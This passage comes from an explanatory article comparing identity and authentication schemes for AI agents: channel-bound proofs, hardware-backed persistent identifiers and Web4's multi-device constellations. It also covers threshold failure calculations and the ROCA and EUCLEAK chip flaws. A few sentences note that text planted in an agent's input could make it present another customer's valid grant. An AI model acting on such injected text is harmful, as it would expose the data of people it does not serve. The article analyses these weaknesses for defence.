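| Proof of key | The agent signed with the key in the grant, and the signature covers a hash of that exact grant | A copied grant without the key |
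| Channel | The proof belongs to this encrypted connection | A proof forwarded from another connection |
| Freshness | The proof includes an unpredictable number that the service generated for one use | A repeat of this morning's proof |
| Attestation, if the service requires it | The result is valid and tied to this connection | A good result borrowed from a clean machine |
| Local policy | Tenant, agent, task, target and permission match what the service expects | The bakery's grant with a request for the bicycle shop's invoices |

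Skipping any required check counts as failure. If a service requires attestation and the agent supplies none, the service must not continue.

The channel check uses a feature of TLS called an exporter. Both ends of a connection can use it to derive the same secret value from the connection's keys. A different connection gives a different value, even between the same two machines. In outline, the calculation is:

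```
grant_hash = SHA-256(fixed label, exact bytes of the grant)
context    = role, interaction type, protocol, intended service,
             grant_hash, task, target, one-use number, attempt number
value      = TLS-Exporter(connection, label, context, 32 bytes)
```

The agent signs hashes of the context and the value, and the service recomputes both. An attacker who forwards messages between the agent and the service has a separate connection to each, so the two ends derive different values and the check fails. The check also fails if somebody moves a proof from one task to another on the same connection, because the context changes. DPoP ties a request to a key but not to a connection. A related draft, *TLS-Session-Bound-Tokens* (2026), ties OAuth tokens to one connection, but Okutomi points out that this alone doesn't establish the right task or target.

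After these checks, the service works out what the agent may do:

effective permission = grant ∩ service policy ∩ request

Suppose the bakery's grant allows the agent to read invoices and send payment reminders, but the service's policy allows outside agents only to read and export. A request to read succeeds because "read" is in all three sets. A request to send reminders fails because the service's policy doesn't allow it, even though the bakery's grant does.

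Finally, the service records the proof as used before it lets the application act, so if two copies arrive at once, only one can succeed. An application session can span several connections, but acceptance lasts for one at most. Okutomi therefore requires a new proof after every reconnection, including when TLS resumes an earlier session. This explains why the title changed from "session-bound" in Okutomi's previous version to "channel-bound" in the current one.

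#### Where the rules stop helping

The bookkeeper's agent probably has a valid grant for the bicycle shop as well. If planted text causes it to open a new request with that grant, the service will accept the request because the tenant matches. Okutomi says that acceptance doesn't prove an action is correct. The rules prevent the service from combining the wrong credentials, but it will still accept a matching set that an agent presents deliberately or by mistake.

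Proof that an agent holds a key can also mislead when one agent creates another. The creator may keep a copy of the new agent's key, or access to whatever signs with it, and could then act as the new agent. To rule this out, a service needs attestation, tied to both the key and the connection, that the creator can't use the key.

Many websites place a gateway or load balancer in front of the application, and the encrypted connection ends there. The application then can't compute the exporter value for the agent's connection, so the direct method doesn't work. Okutomi lists what a method for gateways would have to define but doesn't supply one. The draft also leaves message formats to later documents, so two companies' systems could both follow it and still be unable to communicate. It lists cases that an implementation should reject but reports no implementation.

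### Using both

The two drafts protect against mostly different threats:

| Situation | Drake's lasting identity | Okutomi's one-connection proof |
|---|---|---|
| A banned operator returns under a new name | Costs another device in the top two tiers | No help |
| An agent moves to a new laptop | The identifier stays the same if a spare device has enrolled | Starts afresh with a new proof |
| A thief copies a token | Useless without the key | Useless without the key |
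| A genuine agent presents the wrong customer's grant | No help | The service refuses |
| Malware uses the agent's key on the agent's own machine | The service sees the genuine agent | The service may accept |

Another individual draft, *Agent Principal Binding* (Bu, 2026), similarly notes that a valid organisational identifier doesn't prove that a live agent is present.

The invoicing service could combine the two drafts by storing the bookkeeping agent's aid identifier with the bakery's account. The grant would name that identifier and the key in the agent's chip. On each new connection, the agent would use the chip to sign Okutomi's proof, and the service would check that the identifier, key and tenant belonged together. The bookkeeper could replace a broken laptop without losing the agent's history, and a proof from an earlier connection would still not work on a new one.

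This would take some work. When an agent connects to a service, Okutomi's direct method relies on the agent authenticating with its own certificate, typically during connection setup. Drake allows for such certificates, but 1id.com doesn't offer tokens tied to them.

The drafts also differ on privacy. Okutomi recommends a different identifier for each service where possible, so that services can't easily combine what they know about an agent and the people it works for. Drake wants the agent to keep the same identifier everywhere so that a bad reputation follows it. If the invoicing service and the bookkeeper's bank both store the aid identifier, they can link the agent's work at one to its work at the other. With separate identifiers, they couldn't link the work directly, but they also couldn't warn each other about an agent that had misbehaved.

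## Web4's identity constellation: many factors instead of one credential

Drake's registry enrols chips only from manufacturers on an approved list, so an agent's permanent identity depends on whoever made its chip. The Web4 project aims to remove that dependence by building each identity from several factors that corroborate one another. The group that develops Web4, dp-web4, calls it an open standard and credits the proposal to a company called Metalinxx. *Web4* (Reilly, 2026) describes a different design with the same name.

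Web4's basic credential is the Linked Context Token (LCT). *WEB4*, an August 2025 white paper by Palatov that lists six AI systems as co-authors, defines it as a cryptographic identity that belongs permanently to one holder and cannot be transferred. The holder can be a person, an AI system, an organisation or even a task. Much of the practical detail comes from the project's explainer site, 4-Life.

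### Why a chip maker could not withhold an identity

Suppose Ruth's identity depended entirely on the security chip in her phone. According to 4-Life's *What Could Go Wrong*, the chip's maker could then control her identity by revoking the keys that prove the chip is genuine, blocking certain firmware, or charging for access. Ruth could lose her identity because of a business decision in which she has no say.

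The project addresses this in its *heterogeneous-identity.md* specification. According to dp-web4's summary, the problem of a maker withholding an LCT "dissolves once identity stops being singular". Suppose Ruth enrols an iPhone, a laptop with an Intel TPM and a USB security key from a third company, and any two of them can confirm her identity. If Apple stops cooperating, she loses one factor but can still confirm her identity with the other two.

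For this to work, the factors have to be diverse as well as numerous. If Ruth had an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac, she would still depend on Apple for all three. She must also have enrolled the other devices before the dispute began. Many people own only a phone, so this approach would not solve the problem for them.

4-Life is more cautious than the summary and calls support for several makers a partial mitigation, because Apple and Google dominate smartphones and large companies often end up steering open standards. Which keys work also depends on the service. If the airline accepts only attestation from a few big manufacturers, a key from any other maker won't help Ruth there.

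Metalinxx could also become a gatekeeper. According to dp-web4, Metalinxx owns patents on the technology and grants a free licence for non-commercial and research use, so a company wanting to sell a product based on LCTs would apparently need its permission.

### What the token contains

4-Life's *Linked Context Tokens (LCT)* gives this example of a token for an AI agent:

```
lct:web4:agent:alice.assistant1@Thor#perception
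```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| agent | The kind of holder; it could also be a human, a device, a role or a community |
| alice.assistant1 | Alice created the agent and vouches for it |
| @Thor | It runs on a machine called Thor, which has a TPM |
| #perception | It may only read; it can't run code or delegate |

The token lists the principal, the machine and the scope in one line. That line is only a claim until somebody checks it, and under 4-Life's rule, a service should reject the token if any part is missing or cannot be verified.

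But a name like this doesn't work well as a lasting identifier. If Alice moves the agent to another machine or gives it a different task, the name presumably changes, and services need proof that the old and new names belong to the same agent. The site also shows a second format, which uses a fingerprint of a key in the holder's security chip and a label the holder chooses, such as a pseudonym. This identifier stays the same between sessions, so a helpful answer on Monday still counts in the holder's favour on Friday.

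Palatov writes that nobody can steal an LCT, but 4-Life's *Threat Model & Failure Modes* lists stolen devices among the dangers that hardware binding does not prevent.

### Enrolling, witnessing and recovering

4-Life's *Identity Constellations* describes how a person adds devices. For Ruth the procedure would be:

1. Her phone's security chip creates a key, which becomes the root of her LCT.
2. She scans a QR code to add her laptop. The laptop's TPM creates a separate key, and the phone signs a statement that the laptop belongs to the same identity.
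3. Whenever she uses the two together, they sign records of having seen each other. Each record names both devices, the time and the identity they claim.
4. She adds a security key and sets a recovery threshold of two devices out of three.

If Ruth leaves the phone in a taxi, the laptop and the security key can together revoke it and approve a new one. She keeps her name and her history, and no company has to reset anything. In Drake's scheme, a single surviving device could do this.

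The witness records are supposed to make the identity more convincing as they accumulate. In 4-Life's example, a service learns that five independent chips have witnessed an identity over two years. This would be good evidence if somebody independent had stored the records as the devices made them. Otherwise it proves little, because a person who controls all five devices can sign two years of backdated records in an afternoon. The project plans for optional outside "witness nodes", which universities, companies or individuals would run to check that records are consistent.

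A constellation is most fragile when it is new. While Ruth has enrolled only her phone, that phone is enough to approve a second device, so someone who borrowed it unlocked could enrol their own laptop and control both factors. Once she has two devices, either can recover the identity if the other is lost, according to 4-Life, so a thief with one could presumably revoke the other. Ruth needs a third device so that the two she still has can outvote a stolen one.

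With a recovery threshold of two out of three devices, an attacker needs to compromise only two, because those two can revoke the third and approve a replacement that the attacker owns. 4-Life's claim that an attacker would have to compromise all of a person's devices at the same time therefore overstates the difficulty. The likelihood of such an attack depends on the threshold and on whether one flaw or theft can expose several devices together.

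### How much trust each device adds

4-Life puts numbers on all this. Everyone starts with a trust score of 50%, and good behaviour can raise it as far as a ceiling. The site sets ceilings both by the number of devices and by the type of hardware:

| Basis | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| One device | 50% |
| Two devices | 75% |
| Three or more devices | Up to 90% |
| TPM chip | 90% |
| Secure Enclave | 85% |
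| FIDO2 security key | 75% |
| Software only | 50% |

The project chose these values as design parameters. They don't come from measurements of how often anyone has broken into such an identity.

The ceiling matters because a higher score makes actions cheaper and gives votes more weight. An account at 85% earns about seven times as much for a good contribution as one at 30%. The site is inconsistent about the ceiling for someone with one device. Ruth's laptop alone would have a ceiling of 50% if it were set by the number of devices and 90% if it were set by hardware. Further down the same page, a single device gets between 50% and 75%, and 4-Life's *The Internet Has a Trust Problem* gives a single phone 90%. If 50% is right, a newcomer with one phone can never rise above her starting score, however well she behaves.

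The figures for attack difficulty also differ. For two devices, *Identity Constellations* gives "4x" and the LCT page gives 6.3x. Both look like squares, since 4 is 2 squared and 6.25 is the square of 2.5, the LCT page's figure for one device. If so, both sets of figures multiply the attacker's work by a fixed amount for each extra device, 2 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Neither page defines "1x".

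By the project's own account on 4-Life, three hardware-backed devices provide most of the security benefit and many more would add little. The ceilings fit this pattern, since the second device adds 25 percentage points and the third at most 15. On the same page, however, the chance of detecting an anomaly rises by a flat 15 points with each new witness until it reaches 95%. The site attributes the diminishing returns to "information-theoretic bounds" but doesn't show the calculation.

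None of these numbers measures diversity, although the argument about chip makers depends on it, so three Apple devices count as three. The project does count by origin when several AI models review a risky action. 4-Life's *Web4 Glossary* treats two models from one provider as a single "lineage", because they share training and may share blind spots. Under the same rule for chips, Ruth's three Apple devices would count as one, at least as protection against a decision by Apple.

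"Trust" also has two meanings on the site. Extra devices make Ruth harder to impersonate, but they don't make her more honest. 4-Life explains this by comparing the devices to a passport and a driving licence, and states that they don't raise the trust score. But *Identity Constellations* says that people with more devices witnessing them get a higher trust score. A service that followed this second version might trust a fraudster more because they had several devices.

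### When the holder is an agent

Most of the site's examples involve a person with a phone and a laptop. The phone is usually in a pocket and the laptop on a desk, so a thief who gets one often doesn't get the other. An agent has no devices of its own, and its operator decides what its factors are and where to keep them.

4-Life gives each agent its own LCT, tied to the hardware it runs on. The agent must be labeled as non-human, and its operator must vouch for it. It starts with a small budget for actions. If the agent misbehaves, the operator's own trust score falls too, so the travel company behind trip-agent-7 couldn't escape the consequences by deleting the agent and starting another.

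The glossary contrasts software agents with people and robots, which nobody can copy, and classes a software agent's identity as merely cryptographic. When an operator copies or retrains such an agent, its earned trust carries over only if somebody verifies the continuity. Otherwise, the new instance starts with no trust. An agent with only a software key is subject to the 50% ceiling, the lowest on the scale. According to 4-Life, such key holders generally can't witness for others and have no other devices to help them recover.

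Suppose the travel company tries to improve on that by enrolling the TPM in trip-agent-7's server, a key in its cloud provider's key-management service, and a second server that witnesses the first. The site would count these as three factors, with a ceiling of up to 90%. But if all three belong to one cloud account, someone who steals the administrator's login can probably use all of them, and the provider can switch them all off, for example over an unpaid bill.

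A better set might be the server's TPM, a witness that another company runs, and a security key on an employee's desk. This set would be more resilient but awkward to use. Security keys need a physical touch before they sign, which 4-Life counts as a strength, but nobody will be there to touch one when the agent rebooks a cancelled flight overnight. The factors for routine work therefore have to respond automatically, so malware on the agent's server can trigger them too. The employee's key is still useful for recovery and for rare, risky actions.

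Like the other designs, a constellation can't detect prompt injection, however diverse its factors are.

### The project's own list of dangers

*What Could Go Wrong* is unusually frank for a project's own website, and several of its admissions bear on constellations.

#### Captured witnesses

Outside witnesses can collude or give in to pressure. 4-Life estimates that ten colluding members could manipulate a community of fifty, and says a government could order the witness nodes in its territory to reject certain identities. Its main defence is to have many communities with separate witnesses, so that outsiders can notice when one community is corrupted. 4-Life acknowledges that this limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and calls the governance of witnesses one of the hardest unsolved problems.

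The site also uses a calculation to argue that conspiring isn't worthwhile. It assumes that a lone cheat has a 60% chance of being discovered, and that each further conspirator has the same chance. One cheat then escapes 40% of the time, two escape 16% of the time, and three 6.4%. The multiplication is correct only if each conspirator's chance of being noticed is independent of the others'. Conspirators who coordinate their stories may all escape or all get caught, so adding a third might hardly change the odds.

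The prototype requires witnesses from at least three communities and flags pairs that keep vouching for each other. dp-web4 reports in *Web4 Security Research* that this caught simple cases in simulation, but it doesn't know how the system would cope with a sophisticated cartel.

#### Rich attackers

4-Life puts the hardware for one false identity at $500, so a thousand would cost $500,000. That looks too high, because according to the project's own question-and-answer page, a security key costing about $25 can anchor an identity, although with a ceiling of 75% at best. With those keys, the hardware for a thousand identities would cost $25,000. Each identity would also need months of respectable activity, which used to require patient people, but an attacker can now have AI agents do it.

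In the project's simulations, honest strategies return about 0.93 and strategies with false identities about 0.90. This gap is small enough that slightly cheaper hardware or slightly slower detection might reverse it. 4-Life seems right to list the idea that multi-device witnessing costs enough to deter Sybil attacks under "Assumptions" on the page that summarises its claims.

#### Privacy

Devices that keep witnessing one another create a record that can expose private information. 4-Life lists seven ways this can happen, including through patterns in who vouches for whom and when. Others can see part of a holder's connections up to three steps away. The project proposes to hide the patterns with pseudonyms, random delays, batches of proofs and fake connections, but accepts that it can't prevent leaks completely.

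Checking some factors exposes personal information. In one of the site's examples, a person logs in from Tokyo, the phone's GPS confirms the city, and a smartwatch confirms the wearer's biometrics. To establish that these three factors match, the system has to process the person's location and perhaps their heartbeat. A password would be weaker but would reveal much less to the service.

The site is inconsistent about whether a person can keep parts of her life separate. According to the LCT page, each role gets a separate token to prevent tracking. The question-and-answer page describes one identity with several roles, and says people who need real separation should use another device.

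#### Losing every device

If a fire destroyed Ruth's phone, laptop and security key, trusted contacts might vouch for her through a process the project deliberately made slow so that impostors can't exploit it. 4-Life calls recovery an unsolved problem if she has no such contacts, while Drake's registry rules it out.

### What exists so far

dp-web4 describes Web4 as research-stage work with no production deployment. Its most thorough test is a suite of simulations that covers 424 kinds of attack and detects about 85% of them. The group wrote the simulated attackers itself, and no outside team has tried to break the system. It adds that some of the listed defences, such as shielding against electromagnetic leaks, are standard security practice and not inventions of Web4.

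The 4-Life site makes stronger claims than the repository, where the code is:

| Subject | 4-Life's question-and-answer page | dp-web4's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | All 424 defended | About 85% detected |
| Sybil resistance | Formally proven, with five theorems | No formal proof |
| Incentives | Proof that honesty pays better than cheating | No equilibrium analysis; stakes are "educated guesses" |
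| Stolen device | Its keys become invalid instantly | No mechanism for revoking keys |
| Security chips | Tested with a real Intel TPM | No hardware binding |

The last two rows may not be contradictions. They come from the group's security document of April 2026, which covers the simulations, an archived prototype and some reference code, so other parts of the project may have what these lack. The conflict over Sybil resistance is harder to explain away, because the repository's main page listed formal proofs as a gap again in May. The repository's more modest version is the one to rely on until somebody publishes the theorems and others check them. dp-web4 reports that AI agents maintain its websites in daily cycles without human intervention, which may explain the mismatches.

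The outside review the group cites came from another AI model, Kimi 2.6. It rated the architecture 8.5 out of 10 for coherence but rated the specifications for dealings between communities only 4 for completeness, and dp-web4 wrote two new specifications in response. The criticism seems to have been useful, but the review didn't involve attacking a running system. In its repository, dp-web4 also advertises a score of 94.85% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, but that score doesn't measure how hard an identity is to steal.

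There is little evidence for constellations in particular. 4-Life reports that enrolling several devices works, but the LCT page states that the current prototype only simulates witnessing, both between a person's own devices and by outside nodes. The central claim, that mutual witnessing makes an identity harder to take over, has therefore not been tested on real devices.

The hardware-bound version is also difficult for outsiders to examine. dp-web4's public *hardbound* package specifies what such a version must do, but the working implementation is closed source. The group describes that implementation as a shipped enterprise product in the repository and as internal research on another of its sites. Anyone can install the project's open packages from PyPI, and they include code for checking attestation from security chips. But the introductory example creates an ordinary software key,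 and the version of the example that survives a restart saves that key to disk.

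## When more credentials make an identity safer

Nobody has tested on real devices whether an identity constellation is harder to take over than a single key, but part of the claim can be checked by calculating how often the whole identity will fail, given how likely each device is to fail and which combinations of devices a service accepts. The failure rate depends heavily on which combinations the service accepts, and it is much higher if one fault can affect several devices at once.

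The method comes from research on cryptocurrency wallets, whose owners have no bank to reverse a theft or replace a forgotten key. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) set out the basic model, and *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) extended it to logins in general.

### Four states and a rule

In this model, every credential is in one of four states:

| State | Owner has it | Attacker has it | Example |
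|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No | A security key in Ruth's drawer |
| Lost | No | No | A phone at the bottom of a lake |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes | A key file that malware has copied |
| Stolen | No | Yes | A security key in a thief's pocket |

In *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the ideas behind this scheme more general than wallets and recommends it for accounts of every kind.

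A mechanism is the procedure a service uses to decide who the owner is. In the simplest case it is a rule about which credentials suffice, such as "the phone and the laptop" or "any two of these three devices". The mechanism succeeds if the owner gets in and the attacker doesn't. It can fail through a lockout, when the owner has lost too many credentials, or a break-in, when an attacker has collected enough of them. A stricter rule prevents some break-ins but causes more lockouts.

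Even a few credentials allow many rules. Eyal lists 18 for three keys, including some that give one key more weight, such as "the phone alone, or the laptop and the security key together".

### Why a simple rule is enough

Real services ask for a password, then send a code, then perhaps email a warning. Mouallem and Eyal prove that, in one common setting, these steps make the decision no more secure than a well-chosen rule could. For every mechanism, there is a monotonic Boolean rule that succeeds in every situation where the mechanism does, and possibly in more. A Boolean rule answers yes or no based only on which credentials the requester can show. It is monotonic if showing an extra credential never turns a yes into a no.

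In this asynchronous setting, messages arrive eventually but may take any length of time. Suppose an attacker contacts the airline and nothing has arrived from Ruth. Her message may simply be late, and the airline can never assume that it isn't coming. If the airline would eventually accept the attacker when Ruth sends nothing, it will sometimes accept the attacker when her message is only late. A reliable mechanism must therefore be able to reject the attacker without hearing from Ruth, so a longer conversation doesn't help.

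Mouallem and Eyal illustrate the proof with a service that asks a visitor to click "start", enter a password and then enter a one-time code. If nobody finishes, the service picks a visitor at random. They improve it in stages:

1. In the original version, the owner's messages may arrive too late and the random choice may go against her. There is no situation in which she is certain to win.
2. If each visitor sends everything in one message, the owner always wins when she has both credentials and the attacker has neither.
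3. If a fixed decision replaces the random choice, she also wins when the attacker has just one of the two.

The final version is the rule "password and code". It isn't necessarily the most practical design. A real service may prefer to check the password first, so that it doesn't send codes to people who typed the wrong password.

Their other main result is that, for any two different non-trivial rules, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. (A trivial rule accepts everybody or nobody.) For example, one rule might require Ruth's phone, and another both her phone and her laptop. If she loses the laptop, only the first rule lets her in. If the phone's key leaks while the laptop is safe, only the second keeps the attacker out.

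Ranking such arrangements therefore requires estimating how likely each fault is. Web4's fixed trust ceilings for one, two and three devices don't include those estimates.

### What a second, third and fifth device add

Suppose each of Ruth's devices has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being leaked, nobody steals any, and the faults are independent. These percentages are illustrative.

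One device fails 2% of the time. With two devices and a rule that needs both, Ruth is fine if both are safe, or if one is safe and the other has leaked:

```
0.98² + 2 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98
```

The arrangement still fails 2% of the time. If either device is enough, Ruth is fine when both are safe or when one is safe and the other lost. These cases have the same total probability as before, so the failure rate is also the same. The second device changes only the kind of failure. Almost all failures are lockouts if Ruth needs both devices and break-ins if either is enough.

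Three devices with a quorum of two are much better, because the identity now fails only if the same thing happens to at least two devices:

```
two or three lost:    3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298
two or three leaked:  the same                 = 0.000298
total                                            0.000596, or about 0.06%
```

The total of 0.06% is more than thirty times lower than with a single device. Adding a fourth device doesn't help if Ruth needs three of the four, because the total is still 0.06%. If she has five devices and needs three, it falls to about 0.002%.

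Now add a 0.5% chance that one flaw leaks every device. The flaw defeats any quorum, so for three devices the calculation becomes:

```
0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000596 = 0.00559, or about 0.56%
```

| Devices and rule | Independent faults only | With a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2.5% |
| Two, both or either | 2% | 2.5% |
| Any two of three | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| Any three of four | 0.06% | 0.56% |
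| Any three of five | 0.002% | 0.50% |

The possibility of a shared flaw makes the three-device identity about nine times as likely to fail. It also makes further devices nearly pointless, because the figure in the last column can't fall below 0.5% however many Ruth buys. A shared cause of loss raises the risk in the same way. If there is a 0.5% chance that a manufacturer will stop vouching for all three of her devices, she has a 0.56% chance of a failure, but it will usually be a lockout.

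Buying from different makers helps if no maker supplies enough devices to meet the quorum. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 0.5% chance of a flaw. Ruth is now about three times as likely to own a flawed device, but one flaw no longer gives an attacker two keys, and the failure rate drops to about 0.10%. If two of the three devices come from one maker, the rate is about 0.57%, which is no better than buying all three from one maker. With a quorum of three out of five, she could safely buy two devices from one maker.

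### When extra or different keys don't help

Eyal searched every possible rule for up to five keys and found several cases in which an extra key is useless or harmful. Theft is the main reason, because a stolen key both locks the owner out and helps the attacker. If loss, leakage and theft each have a 1% chance, one key fails 3% of the time. Two keys fail about 4% of the time, whether the rule needs both or accepts either, so the owner would do better to ignore the second key. In general, one key beats two identical ones whenever the difference between the chances of loss and leakage is smaller than the chance of theft.

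If theft is the only possible fault, adding a key to an odd number of keys does not lower the failure rate. The rate still falls roughly exponentially as more keys are added, but in steps. Eyal also found that two-out-of-three is the best rule for three keys in many settings, including most where faults are rare. With four keys and a small risk of theft, the best rule often treats the keys unequally, accepting either one particular key plus any other, or the remaining three together.

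Variety can make things worse too. Eyal gave each of three keys a total fault probability of 10%, divided it between loss and leakage in different ways, and found the best rule for each set:

| The three keys | Best rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All can only be lost | Any one | 0.1% |
| Two can only be lost, one can only leak | Either of the first two; ignore the third | 1% |
| All are equally prone to loss and leakage | Any two | 1.45% |
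| Two are equally prone to both, one can only leak | The third plus either of the others | 1.22% |

Replacing one key with a different kind makes the first set in the table ten times worse and the third set slightly better, so whether an identity benefits from a mixture of weaknesses depends on the numbers. Buying keys from different makers is reliably beneficial for a separate reason, which is that the devices are unlikely to share a cause of failure.

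### Weak credentials under the right rule

The number of possible rules grows so quickly that checking them all soon becomes impractical. Mouallem and Eyal instead sort the possible situations by probability and build a rule that handles the likeliest ones. Their program stops when the remaining possible improvement is smaller than a tolerance the designer sets. It finds nearly optimal rules for up to 12 credentials, and it led them to two uses for credentials that most designers would reject.

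The first is for credentials that are easy to lose but hard to leak, such as a difficult password the owner memorises and never writes down. Mouallem and Eyal gave these a 30% chance of loss and no chance of leakage, and gave regular credentials a 1% chance of each. The best rule accepts any one of the easy-to-lose credentials, or more than half of the regular ones.

With two regular credentials and nothing else, the failure rate is 2%. They report that two additional weak credentials reduce it to 0.6%, but their rule gives that figure with only one:

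```
both regular credentials leak                     0.01²         = 0.0001
one weak credential: it and a regular one lost    0.3 × 0.0199  = 0.0060   total 0.6%
two weak credentials: both and a regular one lost 0.09 × 0.0199 = 0.0018   total 0.19%
```

The result for two better fits their description of the gain as an order of magnitude, since a drop from 2% to 0.6% is only a threefold improvement.

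The other use is for credentials that are easy to leak but hard to lose, such as the answer to a security question about your first pet. Email providers used to accept these answers in place of a password, which made accounts less safe. If each answer has a 30% chance of leaking, an attacker has a 9% chance of knowing two of them, so an account that failed 2% of the time with only a password now fails almost 10% of the time. The best rule requires all the answers in addition to at least half of the regular credentials. With two regular credentials and two questions, the failure rate is again about 0.19%, roughly a tenth of the rate with only a password.

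In their abstract, Mouallem and Eyal claim an improvement of "orders of magnitude" for wallets. Under their assumptions, adding five easy-to-lose credentials to two regular ones would reduce failures more than a hundredfold, though few people could memorise five difficult passwords. The gain also depends on the credentials the user already has. If Ruth already has a two-out-of-three quorum, adding two memorised passwords only halves the failure rate, from 0.06% to 0.03%, because the passwords don't reduce the chance that two of her devices leak.

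The gain also depends on the weak credentials never leaking. An attacker needs only one of them, so if each of the two had even a 1% chance of leaking, the total would return to about 2%.

That assumption is hard to satisfy for an agent. A key that exists only in the memory of a running process is easy to lose because it disappears at every restart, but malware on the same server may be able to read it. Credentials that are easy to leak are more common. Mouallem and Eyal mention that Google already considers a device's location, network address and cookies. An airline could likewise require trip-agent-7 to connect from the travel company's usual addresses, in addition to presenting a key. The agent would lose that factor whenever the company moved it to another data centre.

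### One supplier's code in many devices

Different secure hardware products have shared flaws before. The German chip maker Infineon supplies security chips for computers, identity cards and other companies' security keys, along with a library of cryptographic code that runs on them. Researchers reported a serious flaw in that library in 2017 and a different one in 2024.

#### ROCA

The 2017 flaw, called ROCA, affected keys for RSA, a common signature and encryption method. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which made it feasible to work out the private key from the public one without physical access to the device. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, estimated that the computing time would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

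Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable keys in citizens' identity documents, login tokens and trusted platform modules (TPMs), the chips that check a computer's software as it starts. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more. It lists TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, and identity documents in Slovakia, Spain, Brazil and several other countries. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* adds the YubiKey 4, but only for RSA keys generated on the device. The device's one-time codes were safe, and so was its FIDO U2F function for signing in to websites, which uses elliptic-curve cryptography instead of RSA.

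In 2017, an Estonian with a national identity card, an HP laptop and a YubiKey 4 might have had RSA keys on three devices from three brands, all generated by the same faulty code.

#### EUCLEAK

The flaw published in 2024 was in Infineon's elliptic-curve code. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that one step of the signing calculation varies slightly in duration depending on secret values. An attacker who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes can recover the private key and clone the device. The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. According to NinjaLab, the security company where Roche works, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level security evaluations.

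NinjaLab lists as vulnerable every Infineon security chip that runs Infineon's library, including all of Infineon's TPMs then in existence. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) covers the YubiKey 5 and Security Key series with firmware older than 5.7, the YubiKey Bio before 5.7.2, and the YubiHSM 2, a server product, before 2.4.0. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* covers a competing product line, the iShield Key 1 series, before firmware 3.35.0.

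| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at risk | RSA keys that the library generated | Elliptic-curve signing keys (the ECDSA type) |
| What an attacker needs | The public key and computing time | The device, for minutes, and laboratory equipment |
| Kinds of device | Computers' TPMs, identity documents, some security keys | TPMs, several brands of security key, a server module |
| Safe on the same chips | Elliptic-curve keys | RSA keys |

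The last row complicates one of the remedies that Nemec and colleagues suggested in 2017, which was to switch the affected devices from RSA to elliptic curves. The advice was sound given what was known then, but following it could move people from one flaw in Infineon's library to another that nobody had yet found.

EUCLEAK did not affect all Infineon customers. NinjaLab reports that the products Feitian was selling in 2024 used Infineon chips with Feitian's own library and, as far as it knew, were not vulnerable. German state identity documents were safe for a similar reason. A spokesperson for Germany's federal security agency, the BSI, told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that the flaw affects only Infineon chips used with Infineon's library. The BSI has since recertified some Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Neither Yubico nor Swissbit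 can update security keys already in use, so owners of older keys can't install a fix.

#### How well the cases fit the calculation

ROCA is the closer match to the 0.5% flaw in the illustration, since an attacker could work on all of a victim's keys remotely. But the attacker had to pay to break each key, so breaking two 2,048-bit keys to meet a quorum would have cost $40,000 or more. With EUCLEAK, the attacker must get hold of each device. If Ruth keeps one vulnerable key at home and another at her parents' house, storing them apart still protects her, even though both have the same flaw.

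The 2024 flaw could also reduce the number of factors within one device. A security key with a PIN normally counts as two factors because it requires both possession of the key and knowledge of the PIN. Swissbit warns that for some credentials, an attacker who extracts the private key no longer needs the PIN, which leaves possession as the only factor. Attestation could also fail. Yubico says someone who recovered a device's attestation key could build a fake YubiKey that passes as genuine. A service that trusted an identity because its factors were certified hardware might then be trusting a fake device.

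Yubico advises customers to keep a backup key. This protects well against loss, but a backup of the same model and version would have had the same flaw.

Estonia benefited from having alternatives. ERR News' *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards* reported that cards issued before mid-October 2014 had a different chip and were safe, as was Mobile-ID, a login system based on phone SIM cards. The government encouraged people to sign up for Mobile-ID. In November 2017 it suspended the vulnerable cards' certificates until their owners updated them. *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017) quotes the prime minister as saying there were no known identity thefts. The Information System Authority believes the damage would have been much worse if the cards had not contained several cryptographic libraries. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier,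 2017) quotes a review that recommends depending less on a single identity platform and planning for the replacement of algorithms.

### What counts as a different factor

Whether two devices count as different factors depends on the threat. A flaw in one device's chip may not affect the other, but a burglar could steal both. At least four things about the devices need to differ.

The relevant maker is whoever supplied the chip and the code, which the brand may not reveal. YubiKeys and iShield Keys were competing products that ran the same library. Feitian's keys had the same make of chip as the YubiKey 5 but different code, which was enough to protect them from EUCLEAK. Counting the brands in a constellation would have wrongly treated a YubiKey and an iShield Key as independent, while counting chip makers would have wrongly treated a YubiKey and a Feitian key as the same.

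Keeping the devices and servers that hold credentials in separate locations reduces the risk of losing all the credentials at once, for example to a lost bag or a building fire. Distance also makes attacks that need physical access slower and more expensive.

**Operator.** Two factors are linked if one party can use or disable both. Witnesses run by separate organisations may still be alike in other ways. Nair and Song (2023), in *Decentralizing Custodial Wallets with MFKDF*, object to wallets that split a key among a committee of computers because the computers often have the same design and therefore the same vulnerabilities.

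A **recovery path**, meaning a way to regain access, is part of the acceptance rule even if the designer doesn't think of it as a factor. If Ruth can use two of her three devices or persuade a help desk to reset her identity, the rule is "two out of three, or the help desk". If an impostor has a 1% chance of fooling the help desk, the failure rate rises from 0.06% to about 1%, and most of the benefit of three devices is lost. Factors can also share a recovery path. Two accounts at different companies are one factor if the same email inbox can reset both passwords.

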